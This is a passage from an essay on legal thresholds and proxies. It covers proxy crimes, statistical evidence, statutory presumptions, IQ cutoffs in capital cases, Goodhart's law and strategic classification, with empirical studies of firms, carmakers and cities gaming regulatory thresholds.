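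One reform Boni-Saenz considers is calibration, which would keep chronological age and adjust the laws that use it. A legislature could, for example, review each age limit every ten years against current evidence about the relevant abilities. It could also tie the limit to a fixed level of risk and let the age change automatically, but then a 40-year-old pilot would no longer know when she will have to retire.

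## Whether a rule may burden cases in which the index is wrong

Regular reviews can keep an age limit in line with the evidence, but even an up-to-date limit grounds some pilots who could fly safely. Any imperfect index produces such cases. Whether the law may burden the people affected is a moral question, which lawyers and philosophers have debated mainly in relation to criminal law, where the burden is heaviest.

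### Why follow a rule when it gives the wrong result

Schauer calls the goal behind a rule its background justification. A rule makes a difference only where following it and pursuing its goal lead to different results. A legislature that wants the benefits of a rule therefore has to accept some results that the rule's goal does not support.

One of those benefits can be accuracy. Suppose a rule gives the wrong result in 100 cases out of 1,000, while an official who judged every case on its merits would be wrong in 150. Letting her make exceptions to the rule could produce more mistakes than the rule alone. If she makes 60 exceptions and 25 of them are correct, she removes 25 mistakes and adds 35, for a total of 110. She will believe each exception is right when she makes it, but if all mistakes are equally bad, exceptions help only when more than half of them are right.

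Rules can also be cheaper. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compared rules, whose content the lawmaker settles in advance, with standards such as "drive safely", whose content a court settles after the event. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more for people to interpret and for courts to apply. Suppose a regulator would spend £1 million working out a numerical limit for factories and £100 applying it to each one, whereas judging a factory under a standard would cost £2,100. The rule is cheaper if there are more than 500 factories. If the rule also leads to extra mistakes that cost an average of £500 per factory, the break-even number rises to about 667.

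Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. A speed limit could vary with the weather, the vehicle and the driver's record and still be a rule, while a court applying a standard could ignore most of those facts. Much of the over-inclusion that people blame on rules is due to the rules' simplicity. A legislature can reduce it by adding detail, at some cost, without giving officials any discretion.

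People can also predict how a rule will apply to them, and officials have less opportunity to favour their friends. A driver who has had four drinks is a poor judge of whether he is driving safely. *Proxy Crimes* (Bystranowski and Mungan, 2021) cites experiments by Feldman and Teichman in which people interpreted vague legal standards in their own favour.

This defence assumes that the legislature judges risk better than the people it governs. In *Abstract risk and the politics of the criminal law*, Fissell objects that defenders of over-inclusive crimes have taken this for granted. Many extraneous considerations influence legislators when they deliberate about risk, so he wants them to show for each law that their judgment is better. They can do so for drink-driving limits, where the risk curve is well established, but it would be much harder for a threshold chosen after a single frightening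 incident.

### The objection from the innocent case

None of these benefits goes specifically to the person whom the rule gets wrong. His objection can be put as an argument with two premises:

- A legal burden needs a justification that holds for the person who bears it.
- In an over-included case, the harm that the rule is meant to prevent is absent.

He concludes that the burden is unjustified in his case.

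The second premise is true less often than it seems. A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still exposed other people to a risk, so the rule was not wrong about him. It was wrong only about someone whose driving was no more dangerous than a sober person's. Even he may just have been lucky, if he had no good reason to think he could drive safely. The legal philosopher Douglas Husak calls people "epistemically privileged" only if they know, or justifiably and correctly believe, that what they are doing is safe. He observes that courts would struggle to tell them from the lucky ones.

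The conclusion also depends on the assumption that only the harm in his own case could justify burdening him. Airport security staff search thousands of passengers who carry nothing dangerous. The search is justified even for a harmless passenger, because he is safer if the staff search everyone else, and they have no easy way to find out in advance that he is harmless. This justification satisfies the first premise without supposing that he is a threat.

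The same reply is much less convincing when the burden is a criminal conviction. Unlike a search of a passenger, a conviction is a public condemnation for doing wrong, and the effort saved by not checking whether the defendant did wrong cannot make him deserve it. The philosopher Antony Duff answers that a driver who exempts himself from a limit that his fellow citizens obey shows "civic arrogance", which is a wrong even if he drives well. Duff may be right, but arrogance seems a smaller wrong than endangering people, and courts punish safe and dangerous drivers who break the limit under the same section.

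### Proxy crimes

The objection is strongest against proxy crimes, which Bystranowski and Mungan define as harmless conduct that the state punishes only to reduce some other, harmful conduct. Their main example is possessing burglary tools. A crowbar in a car boot harms no one unless someone uses it to break into a house. Bystranowski and Mungan distinguish such possession from drink-driving, which is dangerous on average even if no further crime follows. Other writers use the term more broadly, for any over-inclusive offence.

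Jeremy Bentham called such crimes "presumed offences" and gave examples from eighteenth-century England. It was a felony for a mother to conceal the birth of an illegitimate child, because concealment suggested infanticide. Removing the marks on shipwrecked goods was a serious crime because it suggested an intention to steal them. Bentham thought that such evidence should be enough to convict people of the suspected offence. He believed that Parliament created separate offences only because it feared that lenient juries would disagree.

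Michael Moore, a legal philosopher who thinks the state should punish only wrongdoers, argues that if carrying the tools makes it practically certain that a man is a burglar, prosecutors can convict him of burglary or attempted burglary and do not need the proxy crime. If carrying them does not make it practically certain, the proxy crime in his view lets prosecutors avoid proving the man's guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Moore also rejects the argument that these laws are justified because early arrests prevent burglaries. Punishing harmless conduct for that reason, he writes, "gives liberty a strong kick in the teeth right at the start".

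Doron Teichman, another legal scholar, replies to the first half of this argument that proxy crimes usually carry lighter penalties than the crimes they stand in for, so the legal system punishes people roughly in proportion to the strength of the evidence against them. This may be a sensible way to distribute punishment among people who are probably guilty, but it still gives an innocent locksmith a reduced sentence when he should receive none.

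Husak is more willing than Moore to accept some over-inclusive offences, particularly where lust or drink impairs people's judgment, as with age-of-consent and drink-driving laws. But he doubts that many other offences fit this description, and he finds it illiberal to assume that legislators generally know better than the individual how risky an act is. He has also argued that drug prohibitions are proxy crimes, which would make proxy crimes a very large category.

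Alexander and Ferzan (2018), in *Is There a Case for Proxy Crimes?*, consider the argument that proxy crimes are needed because a general ban on culpable risk-taking would be too vague. They reply that vagueness has other remedies, and that proxy crimes create a problem about mistakes of law. Most people know without reading a statute that they should not burgle houses. But if a forbidden act is harmless in itself, someone who commits it without having heard of the ban may have done nothing blameworthy. According to Bystranowski and Mungan, Alexander and Ferzan accept that precise rules can help people who are badly placed to judge a risk, but think a defendant should always be able to show that his own act was harmless and that he took the value of following rules seriously. They also hold that a legislator can be right to make a rule and a citizen right to break it.

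The legal scholar Youngjae Lee replies that their rejection is incomplete. If citizens sometimes owe the state obedience, a person may be culpable for disobeying even when the forbidden act is harmless, and saying when requires a theory of what the state may demand. *Mala Prohibita and Proportionality* (Lee 2021) gives the example of someone who offers investment advice for pay without registering as an adviser. The advice may be excellent, but a regulator cannot supervise advisers it does not know about, and the scheme works only if competent advisers register too. This seems a better reason to punish the unregistered adviser than any that applies to the locksmith, whose crowbar does not interfere with any scheme of supervision. It is still a reason to punish the adviser only for not registering, not for defrauding clients.

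The US Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in 1998. Taking more than $10,000 in cash across the US border without reporting it is a crime, mainly because criminals move cash to launder it. Hosep Bajakajian failed to report $357,144 that he was taking abroad to repay a lawful debt. The Court held that confiscating the whole sum would be an unconstitutionally excessive fine. The government could punish him for failing to report the cash, but not as if he were a money launderer.

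### When a proxy crime is worth its cost

Bystranowski and Mungan ask when creating a proxy crime does more good than harm, leaving aside whether anyone deserves punishment. Criminalizing the proxy can make the main crime less profitable, let police intervene before it happens, or make offenders easier to convict. They weigh these benefits against the cost of enforcement and punishment, and the value of the innocent activity that people give up for fear of prosecution.

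In the simplest case the penalty is negligible, so it deters nobody and all the benefit comes from early intervention. Let γ be the proportion of people who are potential offenders, H the average harm each would do, and p the share of that harm which police prevent. Let k be the fixed cost of a prosecution to the person charged, and let c and b be the shares of offenders and of innocent people who suffer it. It follows from their formula that the law does more good than harm when

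pH > k[c + b(1 − γ)/γ].

The left-hand side is the harm prevented per offender. The right-hand side is the expected cost of prosecutions per offender, including prosecutions of innocent people. Suppose a tenth of the people who carry certain tools are burglars, each of whom would do £5,000 of damage, and police prevent 15% of that damage. They charge 20% of the burglars and 5% of the other carriers, at a cost of £1,000 each. The benefit is £750 per burglar and the cost is £1,000 × (0.2 + 0.05 × 9) = £650, so the law is just worthwhile. If only a twentieth were burglars and the charging rates stayed the same, the cost would be £1,150 per burglar and the law would do more harm than good.

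The effect of heavier penalties also depends on how people respond. The case for a proxy crime weakens if burglars are undeterred while plumbers stop carrying their tools. A law against possessing any tool useful in a burglary would let police stop many burglars, but also almost any tradesman. New York courts have convicted people for possessing a screwdriver. Banning only a short list of specialized tools would spare tradesmen but miss burglars who use ordinary ones. The cash-reporting law places little burden on honest travellers because they can comply by completing a form.

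A legislature can use this account to identify which proxy crimes are wasteful, but the account does not answer the innocent person's objection. Under it, a large enough benefit to others can outweigh the harm of prosecuting him, and he denies that the state may prosecute him on that basis.

Bystranowski and Mungan's practical proposal goes further towards meeting his objection, because it would let the defendant escape conviction by proving that his conduct was innocent. Bribery is hard to prove because the prosecutor must show that an official did something in return for a gift. Under their proposal, accepting the gift would be a crime, but the official could defend himself by showing that he gave nothing in return. If neither side has evidence on that point, an official charged with bribery is acquitted, but one charged with accepting a gift is convicted. This makes sense if the official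 has better access to the evidence. But even an official who made no secret bargain may find that hard to prove, and the defence gives little protection to innocent people who cannot document their innocence.

### The gatecrasher and the blue bus

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen gave a simpler example of holding someone liable because of a correlation. Of 1,000 people watching a rodeo, only 499 paid. The organizers sue one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of a ticket. There is a 50.1% chance that he did not pay, and a claimant in a civil case normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than false. Yet almost everyone thinks the spectator should win. If this evidence were enough, the organizers could sue all 1,000 spectators in turn and collect from every one of them, including the 499 who had already paid.

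The blue-bus problem comes from a real case. Mrs Smith said that a negligently driven bus on Main Street had caused her accident. Thomson (1986) recounts in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* that her evidence against the defendant was that it had the only franchise to run a bus line on that street. A Massachusetts court ruled in 1945 that this was not enough. In later versions, a company with blue buses runs most of the buses in town, and nobody saw the colour of the one that caused the accident. Ross notes that psychologists have found in experiments that people other than philosophers are also reluctant to hold the company liable.

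In Thomson's version, 60% of the cabs in town belong to Red Cab, so the probability that a Red Cab vehicle caused the accident is 0.6. She argues that a court needs evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the fact in dispute. If a witness says that the cab was red, its colour probably caused her to say so. Red Cab's market share has no such connection, since it would be the same whichever company was responsible. A court that relied on market share could reach the right verdict only by luck.

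Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare point out that Thomson's preference for individualized evidence, which is causally connected to the facts, cannot rest on such evidence making a claim more probable. A witness who saw the cab for a second in the dark may raise the probability only slightly, while a 99% market share would raise it a great deal. Thomson therefore needs another reason why the causal connection matters, and it is not obvious why a court should prefer that connection to being right more often.

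David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher answer with an argument from incentives. The evidence against the spectator would have been the same if he had bought a ticket. If courts accept such evidence, he gains nothing by paying, because his chance of being held liable does not depend on what he does. Suppose the penalty is £100, and a ticket inspector would correctly identify 90% of gatecrashers and wrongly accuse 10% of those who paid. Gatecrashing then raises a spectator's expected penalty from £10 to £90 if courts rely on the inspector, but leaves it unchanged if they rely on the attendance figures alone. On this view, courts should care whether evidence depends on what the defendant did because the law is supposed to influence what people do.

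### Rules announced in advance

Neither argument applies directly to most legal thresholds. When a court convicts a driver for being over the alcohol limit, the breath test satisfies Thomson's requirement, because it is evidence about him in particular and the alcohol he drank caused the reading. The legislature relies on statistics earlier, when it decides that driving over the limit is dangerous enough to forbid. Moore would say this only hides the problem, because the legislature has replaced the fact that matters with an easily proved one.

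But people can avoid liability under a statutory threshold by complying with it, whereas the spectator who bought a ticket could do nothing more to avoid liability in court. A driver who knows the alcohol limit can take a taxi. If he would have driven safely while over the limit, the law makes him give up a harmless journey, which is a much smaller grievance than being punished for something he did not do. The size of the grievance depends on what he has to give up. A fifteen-year-old cannot change her age, but she can comply with a minimum driving age of sixteen by waiting a year.

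Rules announced in advance also pass the incentive test, in the sense that they give people a reason to comply. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher's argument requires more than this if the aim is to reduce the harm. A water company that can meet a coliform limit by adding chlorine has an incentive to improve the index but not to remove the danger.

A law that burdens a person based only on his index, whatever he does, is closer to the rodeo case. If a state detained men of 18 to 20 because they are more likely than other people to drive drunk, a young man could not avoid detention by staying sober. Oklahoma's beer law in *Craig v. Boren* was milder, since it only barred the sale of beer to young men.

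### How American courts test presumptions

American courts have set explicit limits on one kind of proxy, the statutory presumption, which allows a jury to infer one fact from proof of another. In *Tot v. United States* (1943), the US Supreme Court considered a law that forbade people with convictions for violent crime to receive guns that had crossed state lines. Prosecutors had to prove only that the defendant possessed a gun, and the jury could presume that he had received it illegally. The Court struck down the presumption. In a passage that Bystranowski and Mungan quote, it required a "rational connection between the fact proved and the ultimate fact presumed", based on common experience. Possession alone did not meet this test, because a defendant might have bought his gun locally or before the law existed.

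The Court also rejected the argument that the defendant could more easily explain where the gun came from. Convenience could justify a presumption only if the defendant had better access to the evidence and having to present it caused him no unfairness or hardship.

*Leary v. United States* (1969) made the test more exact. Police had found marijuana on members of Timothy Leary's group near the Mexican border, and a statute let the jury presume from possession that he knew it had been imported illegally. The Court held that a criminal presumption is unconstitutional unless one can say "with substantial assurance" that the presumed fact is more likely than not to follow from the proved one. Most marijuana in the country did come from abroad, but the Court was not satisfied that most people who possessed it knew this. In statistical terms, the test requires a predictive value above 50%, so the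 index of faulty chemical plants, at 16%, would fail it.

A criminal conviction normally requires much more than a probability of 51%. In *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen* (1979), the Court kept the *Leary* test for presumptions that the jury may reject and indicated that a presumption the jury must accept would need stronger support.

Lower courts have used the same reasoning against proxy crimes. In *Benton v. United States* (1956), police searched a man's car and found tools including a sledgehammer, two wrecking bars, a knotted rope and a drill. The statute made him guilty unless he could satisfactorily account for possessing tools that "reasonably may be employed in the commission of any crime". Judge Bazelon held that possessing such tools had no rational connection to intending a crime, because they have so many legitimate uses. He thought a similar presumption might be acceptable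 for things like opium or lottery tickets, which in his experience people generally held for illicit purposes.

Legislatures can easily avoid these tests. If Congress cannot let a jury presume an element of an offence, it can often remove the element. Driving with a blood alcohol level above the legal limit is itself an offence, so there is nothing to presume, and no American court asks whether a driver at 0.08 would more likely than not have crashed. Legislatures can also turn an element into a defence. The Supreme Court held in *Mullaney v. Wilbur* (1975) that a state could not make a defendant disprove a fact crucial to his degree of guilt. Two years later, in *Patterson v. New York*, it let New York require a murder defendant to prove extreme emotional disturbance, because the statute treated this as a defence. The tests therefore constrain how a legislature writes a proxy into law more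 than which proxy it chooses.

### The error band in *Hall v. Florida*

*Hall v. Florida* concerned a different kind of mistake, measurement error. Even if an IQ of 70 were the perfect dividing line, Florida's cut-off could misclassify a prisoner because the test has a margin of error. The Congressional Research Service quotes the majority as saying that intellectual disability is "a condition, not a number".

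Psychologists describe the imprecision with the standard error of measurement, the typical distance between a person's recorded score and his true score, meaning the average he would get over many equivalent tests. If the standard error is 2.5 points and the errors follow a normal distribution, a 95% range extends about 5 points either side of the recorded score, so a score of 75 gives a range of 70 to 80. This is why a prisoner who scores 75 or below may now present other evidence.

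| Recorded score | Chance that the true score is 70 or below |
|---|---|
| 71 | 34% |
| 72 | 21% |
| 73 | 12% |
| 74 | 5% |
| 75 | 2% |

These figures assume that, before the test, a true score slightly below the recorded one was as likely as one slightly above it. In the general population the lower score is less likely, because fewer people have an IQ of 69 than of 75. Allowing for this reduces the figure for a recorded score of 72 from 21% to about 13%. But prisoners who claim to have an intellectual disability are not a random sample of the population, and the right figure for them could be higher than 21%.

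Even a small chance that the true score is 70 or below matters, because missing it could lead to a wrongful execution. At a recorded score of 75, a fuller inquiry is worthwhile if missing a true score of 70 or below is more than about 43 times as bad as an unnecessary hearing. Few people would think a wrongful execution is only 43 times as bad.

The Court reduced the harm from measurement error by moving the line from 70 to 75, even if the new line is also arbitrary and has an error band of its own. A prisoner with a true score of 69 has about a 34% chance of scoring above 70 but less than a 1% chance of scoring above 75. Many prisoners with true scores of 73 or 74 will also fall below the new line, but they gain only the chance to present more evidence. Washington State similarly limits the harm from error by giving drivers the benefit of the lower of two breath readings.

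### *Hamm v. Smith*

*Hall* explains how to read one score, but many prisoners have several. The prisoner in *Moore v. Texas* (2017) had six valid scores, averaging 70.66. The US Supreme Court held that because the lower end of his range was at or below 70, the Texas court had to consider how well he coped with everyday life. A harder case came to the Supreme Court from Alabama, where a prisoner must prove an IQ of 70 or below, significant difficulties in everyday functioning, and that both began before he was 18.

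Joseph Smith, whom an Alabama jury convicted of a 1997 murder, scored above 70 on all five IQ tests he had taken. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hamm v. Smith* (2026) lists scores of 75 and 74 at school, 72 in 1998, and 74 and 78 on tests given by the two sides' experts during the federal proceedings. Alabama suggested several ways to combine the scores, including using the average, the median or the highest score.

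| Method | Result for Smith |
|---|---|
| Lowest score, with its error range | 72 (69 to 75) |
| Median | 74 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Highest score, with its error range | 78 (72 to 83) |
| Overlap of the three error ranges in the opinion | 72 to 75 |

Only the first of these brings Smith to 70 or below, and using it alone would be a statistical mistake. If a person takes five tests with independent errors of the size assumed above, his lowest score will average about 2.9 points below his true score. A man with a true IQ of 75 should therefore expect a lowest score of about 72, which is what Smith got. Averaging the five scores would reduce the standard error to about 1.1 points and give a 95% range of roughly 72 to 77, which excludes 70.

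Averaging scores reduces only the errors that differ from test to test. Practice can raise later scores, and a test's outdated norms inflate the scores of everyone who takes it. If all five of Smith's scores were a few points too high for such reasons, their average would also be a few points too high, even though it would be more precise than any single score.

The district court called this a "close case" and found that Smith's scores were not consistently high enough to rule out a disability. So instead of choosing a formula, it examined his school records, his family's testimony and other psychological tests, and concluded that he was intellectually disabled. The court of appeals agreed. When the Supreme Court asked it to clarify its reasons, it said it had considered all the evidence, and it rejected any rule that the lower end of the lowest score's range is decisive.

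The Supreme Court then agreed to decide whether and how courts may consider the cumulative effect of several IQ scores. On 21 May 2026 it dismissed the case as "improvidently granted", meaning that the Court should not have taken it, so the ruling in Smith's favour stands. Sherman (2026), in *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama's bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability*, reports that Justices Kavanaugh and Barrett joined the three liberal justices in dismissing the case.

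Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, explained that all the parties agreed the Constitution prescribes no single formula, and that the lower courts had not heard evidence about the competing methods. Justice Alito dissented. According to the Congressional Research Service, he complained that the Court had left lower courts without "workable rules", and he thought the court of appeals had relied on the bottom of the range for Smith's lowest score, which he called "flagrantly unsound". He was right about the method, but the court of appeals had expressly denied using it. Justice Thomas would have gone further and overruled the 2002 decision that forbids executing people with intellectual disabilities.

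The dismissal leaves *Hall* in force. It does not settle whether a state may require courts to use the average or the median, or whether a prisoner with one low score and several higher ones must always be allowed to present other evidence. Until the Court decides these questions, two states could treat prisoners with identical scores differently.

### People, companies and products

Many numerical limits apply to businesses. Fissell mentions limits on the concentration of pollutants in emissions, a US ban on banks owning more than 3% of a hedge fund, and a New York law that requires ice cutters to fence off the hole until the new ice is three inches thick. A company that violates such a limit harmlessly can make the same argument as the safe drunk driver, but parts of the argument are weaker for a company.

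The complaint about undeserved condemnation mostly does not apply to companies and products. A company cannot feel shame or lose years of its life in prison, and a regulator does not wrong a product by keeping it off the market. A company also has no claim to respect as an individual, and that claim is much of why it is offensive to judge a young man by the arrest record of his sex. But people own companies and work for them, and a fine that closes a factory may leave its employees without a livelihood. Patients are also harmed when a regulator wrongly withholds a drug. A legislature should count these harms, but it can usually weigh them against benefits to other people, which it could not do with the conviction of an innocent person.

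The difference is smaller for a sole trader, whose business losses are his own. It disappears when the law punishes individuals for what their company does. An unregistered investment adviser in the United States, for example, can go to prison for up to five years, so every objection to proxy crimes applies.

Large companies can also absorb mistakes better. A firm with hundreds of products may lose money on one that a regulator wrongly flags and gain on another that is wrongly cleared, so an index that is accurate on average treats the firm tolerably well overall. A prisoner facing execution has only one case, so no gain elsewhere can offset an error in it. Small firms are in between, and a fixed compliance cost that a large competitor can easily afford may drive them out of the market.

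Several other objections do apply to companies. Companies need fair warning as much as people do, since they may commit money years before a rule applies to them. A firm just above the threshold can fairly ask why it bears a burden that an almost identical competitor avoids. The incentive problem may be worse, because companies can hire specialists to find the cheapest way to lower an index without reducing the harm. The reasoning in *Hall* applies wherever the measurement error is large compared with the distance to the threshold, although the remedy can be more modest when the consequence is a form to fill in.

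A right to rebut the presumption works better for companies than for most criminal defendants. *Tot* allowed convenience to count only when the defendant has better access to the evidence and would not suffer unfairly from having to produce it. A manufacturer usually knows far more about its product than the regulator does, and can pay for tests. The EU's presumption about AI models relies on this kind of advantage. But a company may be no more able than its regulator to prove that a new product will never cause a rare disaster. In that case, the right to rebut helps the company as little as it helps an official who has to prove that he made no secret bargain.

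## Natural indices and indices that the regulated can choose

It is also easier for companies than for most individuals to change the number that determines whether a rule applies to them. A person who turns 65 cannot change their age, but a firm that reaches 50 employees can dismiss one. If enough firms do this to avoid a rule, the number of employees may stop predicting the harm that it predicted when the legislature chose it.

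### How relying on a correlation can weaken it

The British economist Charles Goodhart described this problem in a 1975 paper on monetary policy, writing that a regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually quote a shorter, stronger version, that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Goodhart described only a tendency, and it has exceptions. Blood alcohol, for example, still predicts crashes after more than half a century of legal limits on it.

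*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the correlation between a metric and a goal can collapse. In its model, a regulator cares about the goal but can observe only the metric, and selects every case in which the metric reaches some threshold.

The regressional effect comes from error in the metric. Suppose an agency inspects every factory with a pollution reading of 120 or more. True emissions average 100 with a standard deviation of 10, and the readings add random error with the same standard deviation. If both are normally distributed, factories with a reading of 120 have true emissions of about 110 on average, because about half of the excess over 100 is error. The inspectors will therefore tend to find less pollution than the readings indicate, even if no factory has reacted to the rule. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no imperfect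 metric can avoid this. The effect is usually mild, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that it can become severe if extreme errors are much more common than extreme true values. Among the highest readings, a higher reading can then indicate a lower true value, so raising the threshold would make the selection worse.

An extremal effect occurs when officials use the index outside the range in which anyone has checked it. Manheim and Garrabrant mention wind gauges that read too low in winds stronger than they were designed to measure. If officials close a bridge only when the gauge reads near the top of its range, the wind may by then be far stronger than the reading.

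In the causal variant, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the index and the goal, as chlorination did for the coliform test in Milwaukee.

The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own aims. Caixin Global's *Northern China Chokes on Fake Emissions Data* (2017) reports that police in the Chinese city of Xi'an arrested five local environmental officials for acts such as stuffing cotton yarn into the pipes of air-quality detectors. This improved the readings without improving the air. China's top court and prosecutors soon made this kind of tampering a crime.

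Regressional and extremal effects can occur even if nobody reacts to the rule, so they also affect natural indices such as age. Adversarial effects require someone who can change the index, or at least its measured value.

### Who moves across the line

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this reaction as a game. Jury publishes a rule that accepts some cases and rejects others. Contestant reads the rule and can change his index, at a cost, before Jury applies it. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he gains 2 by crossing the line and does so only if the cost is less than 2. Jury wants to classify cases correctly by their original values. In the paper's example, a school admits pupils partly by the number of books in their home, which correlates with success at school. Parents who learn this can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

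The same reasoning applies to a legal duty. Suppose every plant storing 100 tonnes or more of a dangerous chemical must follow a safety programme that costs £50,000 a year. Each tonne a plant gives up costs it £4,000 a year. Plants store whole tonnes, so a plant escapes the duty by reducing its stock to 99 tonnes.

| Tonnes stored before the rule | Tonnes to give up | Yearly cost of moving | Response |
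|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 2 | £8,000 | Moves to 99 |
| 105 | 6 | £24,000 | Moves to 99 |
| 111 | 12 | £48,000 | Moves to 99 |
| 112 | 13 | £52,000 | Stays and accepts the duty |
| 150 | 51 | £204,000 | Stays and accepts the duty |

Every plant with 100 to 111 tonnes moves down to 99, leaving a cluster there and a gap just above it. Economists look for this pattern in real data. Larger plants stay where they are because getting below the threshold would cost them more than complying.

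A regulator who foresees this can publish a lower line. If the duty starts at 88 tonnes, a plant must cut its stock to 87 tonnes to escape it. That is worthwhile for every plant with up to 99 tonnes and for none with 100 or more, so the duty falls on exactly the plants the regulator had in mind. But a plant with 99 tonnes spends £48,000 a year to avoid a duty that the regulator never wanted it to bear. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows more generally that the rule that works best for the institution puts a high burden on the people it judges. Such a rule can also be unfair, because some groups can change their index more easily than others. A company that can cut its stock for £2,000 a tonne would find it worthwhile to bring plants with up to 111 tonnes below the lower line.

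Finding the best rule is this easy only when the costs have a simple structure. Hardt and colleagues obtained their main results for "separable" costs, where the cost of a move is a value for the new position minus a value for the old one, or zero if the result is negative. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) notes that the best rule is then always a threshold, but calls the assumption unrealistic because it implies that between any two positions, moving in at least one direction is free. This may hold for a plant that can increase its stock whenever it likes, but not for a firm that pays both to hire workers and to dismiss them. Hardt and colleagues found that without such an assumption, even approximating the best rule can be computationally intractable. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a locally optimal rule is also hard.

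Some institutions try to prevent gaming by keeping their rules secret, as in credit scoring. Hardt and colleagues doubt that this works for long, since rules leak and outsiders can infer them from the decisions. Legislatures cannot keep their rules secret, because people have to know the law to obey it.

### Gaming and real improvement

The model treats every move as a disguise, but a plant that gives up 12 tonnes of a dangerous chemical may really have become safer. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separate the two possibilities. Gaming changes how the rule classifies someone without changing the outcome that matters, while improvement changes both. They measure the improvement a rule brings about as the average outcome after everyone has responded, minus the average outcome before:

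I(f) = E[Y after the response to f] − E[Y]

Here f is the rule and Y is the outcome, scored so that higher is better. Suppose an employer favours programmers who contribute to open-source software, which anyone may use and modify. Applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing makes them better programmers, I(f) is positive. If good programmers just tend to contribute more, the employer gets more contributions but no more skill. The data on past applicants could look the same in both cases.

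Miller and colleagues prove that a procedure that reliably finds improving rules must already contain causal knowledge. Suppose a procedure uses the data and the difficulty of changing each variable to find a rule that brings about improvement, or reports that none exists. It could then be applied to two directly linked variables, such as contributions and skill, when nobody knows which causes the other. The procedure would look for a rule that raises skill, assuming that people can change their contributions effortlessly and cannot directly change anything else. If it finds one, contributions cause skill; if it reports that none exists, skill causes contributions. Repeating this for each linked pair reveals the direction of causation throughout the system, which observational data alone generally cannot do.

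The theorem assumes that whenever one variable causes another, some change to the first would improve the second. It applies only to procedures that always work, so a regulator with a single rule might still succeed by chance. Miller and colleagues also say that regulators can acquire the causal knowledge, for instance by experiment. But a regulator who has only a correlation cannot tell whether a limit will lead to improvement or to gaming.

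It is also not enough to check whether the index itself causes the outcome. Miller and colleagues give an example in which a rule uses only a non-causal index and still leads to improvement, because changing the index costs less when something that does matter changes with it. Their algebra can be applied to a water company. Let x be the improvement in its sewers, which makes the water safer by the same amount, and let z be the improvement in its test result, which does not itself make the water safer. Each point of z earns the company 1, and the changes cost x² − xz + z²/2. Raising the test result by two points costs 2 if the company works on the result alone, but only 1 if it also improves the sewers by one point. The company's best choice is x = 1 and z = 2, so the water becomes safer. If only the cost changed, to x²/2 + z²/2, the company would choose x = 0 and z = 1, and the water would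 be no safer.

### What firms, carmakers and cities did

French law requires a firm that reaches 50 employees to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, form a health and safety committee, introduce a profit-sharing plan and send the government monthly reports on its employment contracts. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2012) examined tax records of French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally declines smoothly with size, but the French data showed a bulge starting at about 46 employees and a sharp drop between 49 and 50. American data showed no such bulge.

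There were also fewer firms well above 50 workers than the pattern below the threshold would predict, which suggests that the duties add to the cost of every worker. Garicano and colleagues estimated that the duties were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the overall loss at 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely to absorb the cost. The bulge just below 50 is plain in the raw data, but these figures depend on an economic model. They also measure only lost output and leave out any effect of the duties on employees. Staying at 49 does not make a firm's workplace safer, and its workers go without the safety committee it would need at 50.

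Carmakers responded to Japan's fuel-economy standards by making some cars heavier, which made the harm worse. The required fuel economy drops in steps as weight increases, so a carmaker can get an easier target by adding a few kilograms. Weight determines how strict the rule is here, rather than serving as a proxy for pollution. Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined all new models on sale from 2001 to 2013. At each step they found more than twice as many models as at neighbouring weights, in clusters only 10 kilograms wide. When the government introduced a new schedule with steps at different weights in 2009, the clusters moved to the new steps, which is very hard to explain as coincidence or a taste for round numbers.

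Ito and Sallee estimate that carmakers made about 10% of vehicles heavier because of the rule, by 110 kilograms on average. This percentage counts each version of a model once, regardless of sales. Heavier cars burn more fuel and are more dangerous to other people on the road, and the researchers roughly estimate the loss from the added danger at $1 billion a year. They also found that relating the standard to weight had a benefit, because a single standard would have cost the makers of large cars much more to meet. In their theory, the distortion is larger when companies can change the attribute more easily.

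Not every threshold produces a cluster. Ito and Sallee cite research in which livestock farmers kept their operations small to stay under a regulatory limit. They also cite a study of the US Clean Air Act, which exempts small firms in polluted counties. That study found that firms moved to less regulated counties, but it found no sign that they manipulated their size.

In China, cities reported their own air pollution data, so officials could change the reading without changing the pollution. From 2006 to 2010, the central government gave cities up to 20 points in an annual environmental assessment according to their share of "blue-sky days", on which an air pollution index was below 100. A city with automated monitoring got all 20 points if more than 85% of days qualified and none if fewer than 30% did. Between those limits, each extra day was worth about a tenth of a point. The results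 could affect officials' careers.

*Effortless Perfection* (Ghanem and Zhang, 2013) analysed daily pollution readings from 113 cities between 2001 and 2010. Closing factories or banning cars for a time might honestly produce many blue-sky days just under the limit, but officials cannot control the air precisely, so the number of days should not drop suddenly just above it. In about half the cities, it did drop suddenly for PM10, particles of up to 10 micrometres, which usually decided whether a day qualified. Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen dioxide, which seldom made the difference, showed no such drop. Suspicious readings were most common on days with good visibility, when residents were less likely to notice the pollution. Ghanem and Zhang had no independent measurements for most cities and describe their results as suggestive. *A Censored Maximum Likelihood Approach to Quantifying Manipulation*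 (Ghanem, Shen and Zhang, 2020) estimated that manipulation produced between 4% and 16.8% of Beijing's reported blue-sky days each year.

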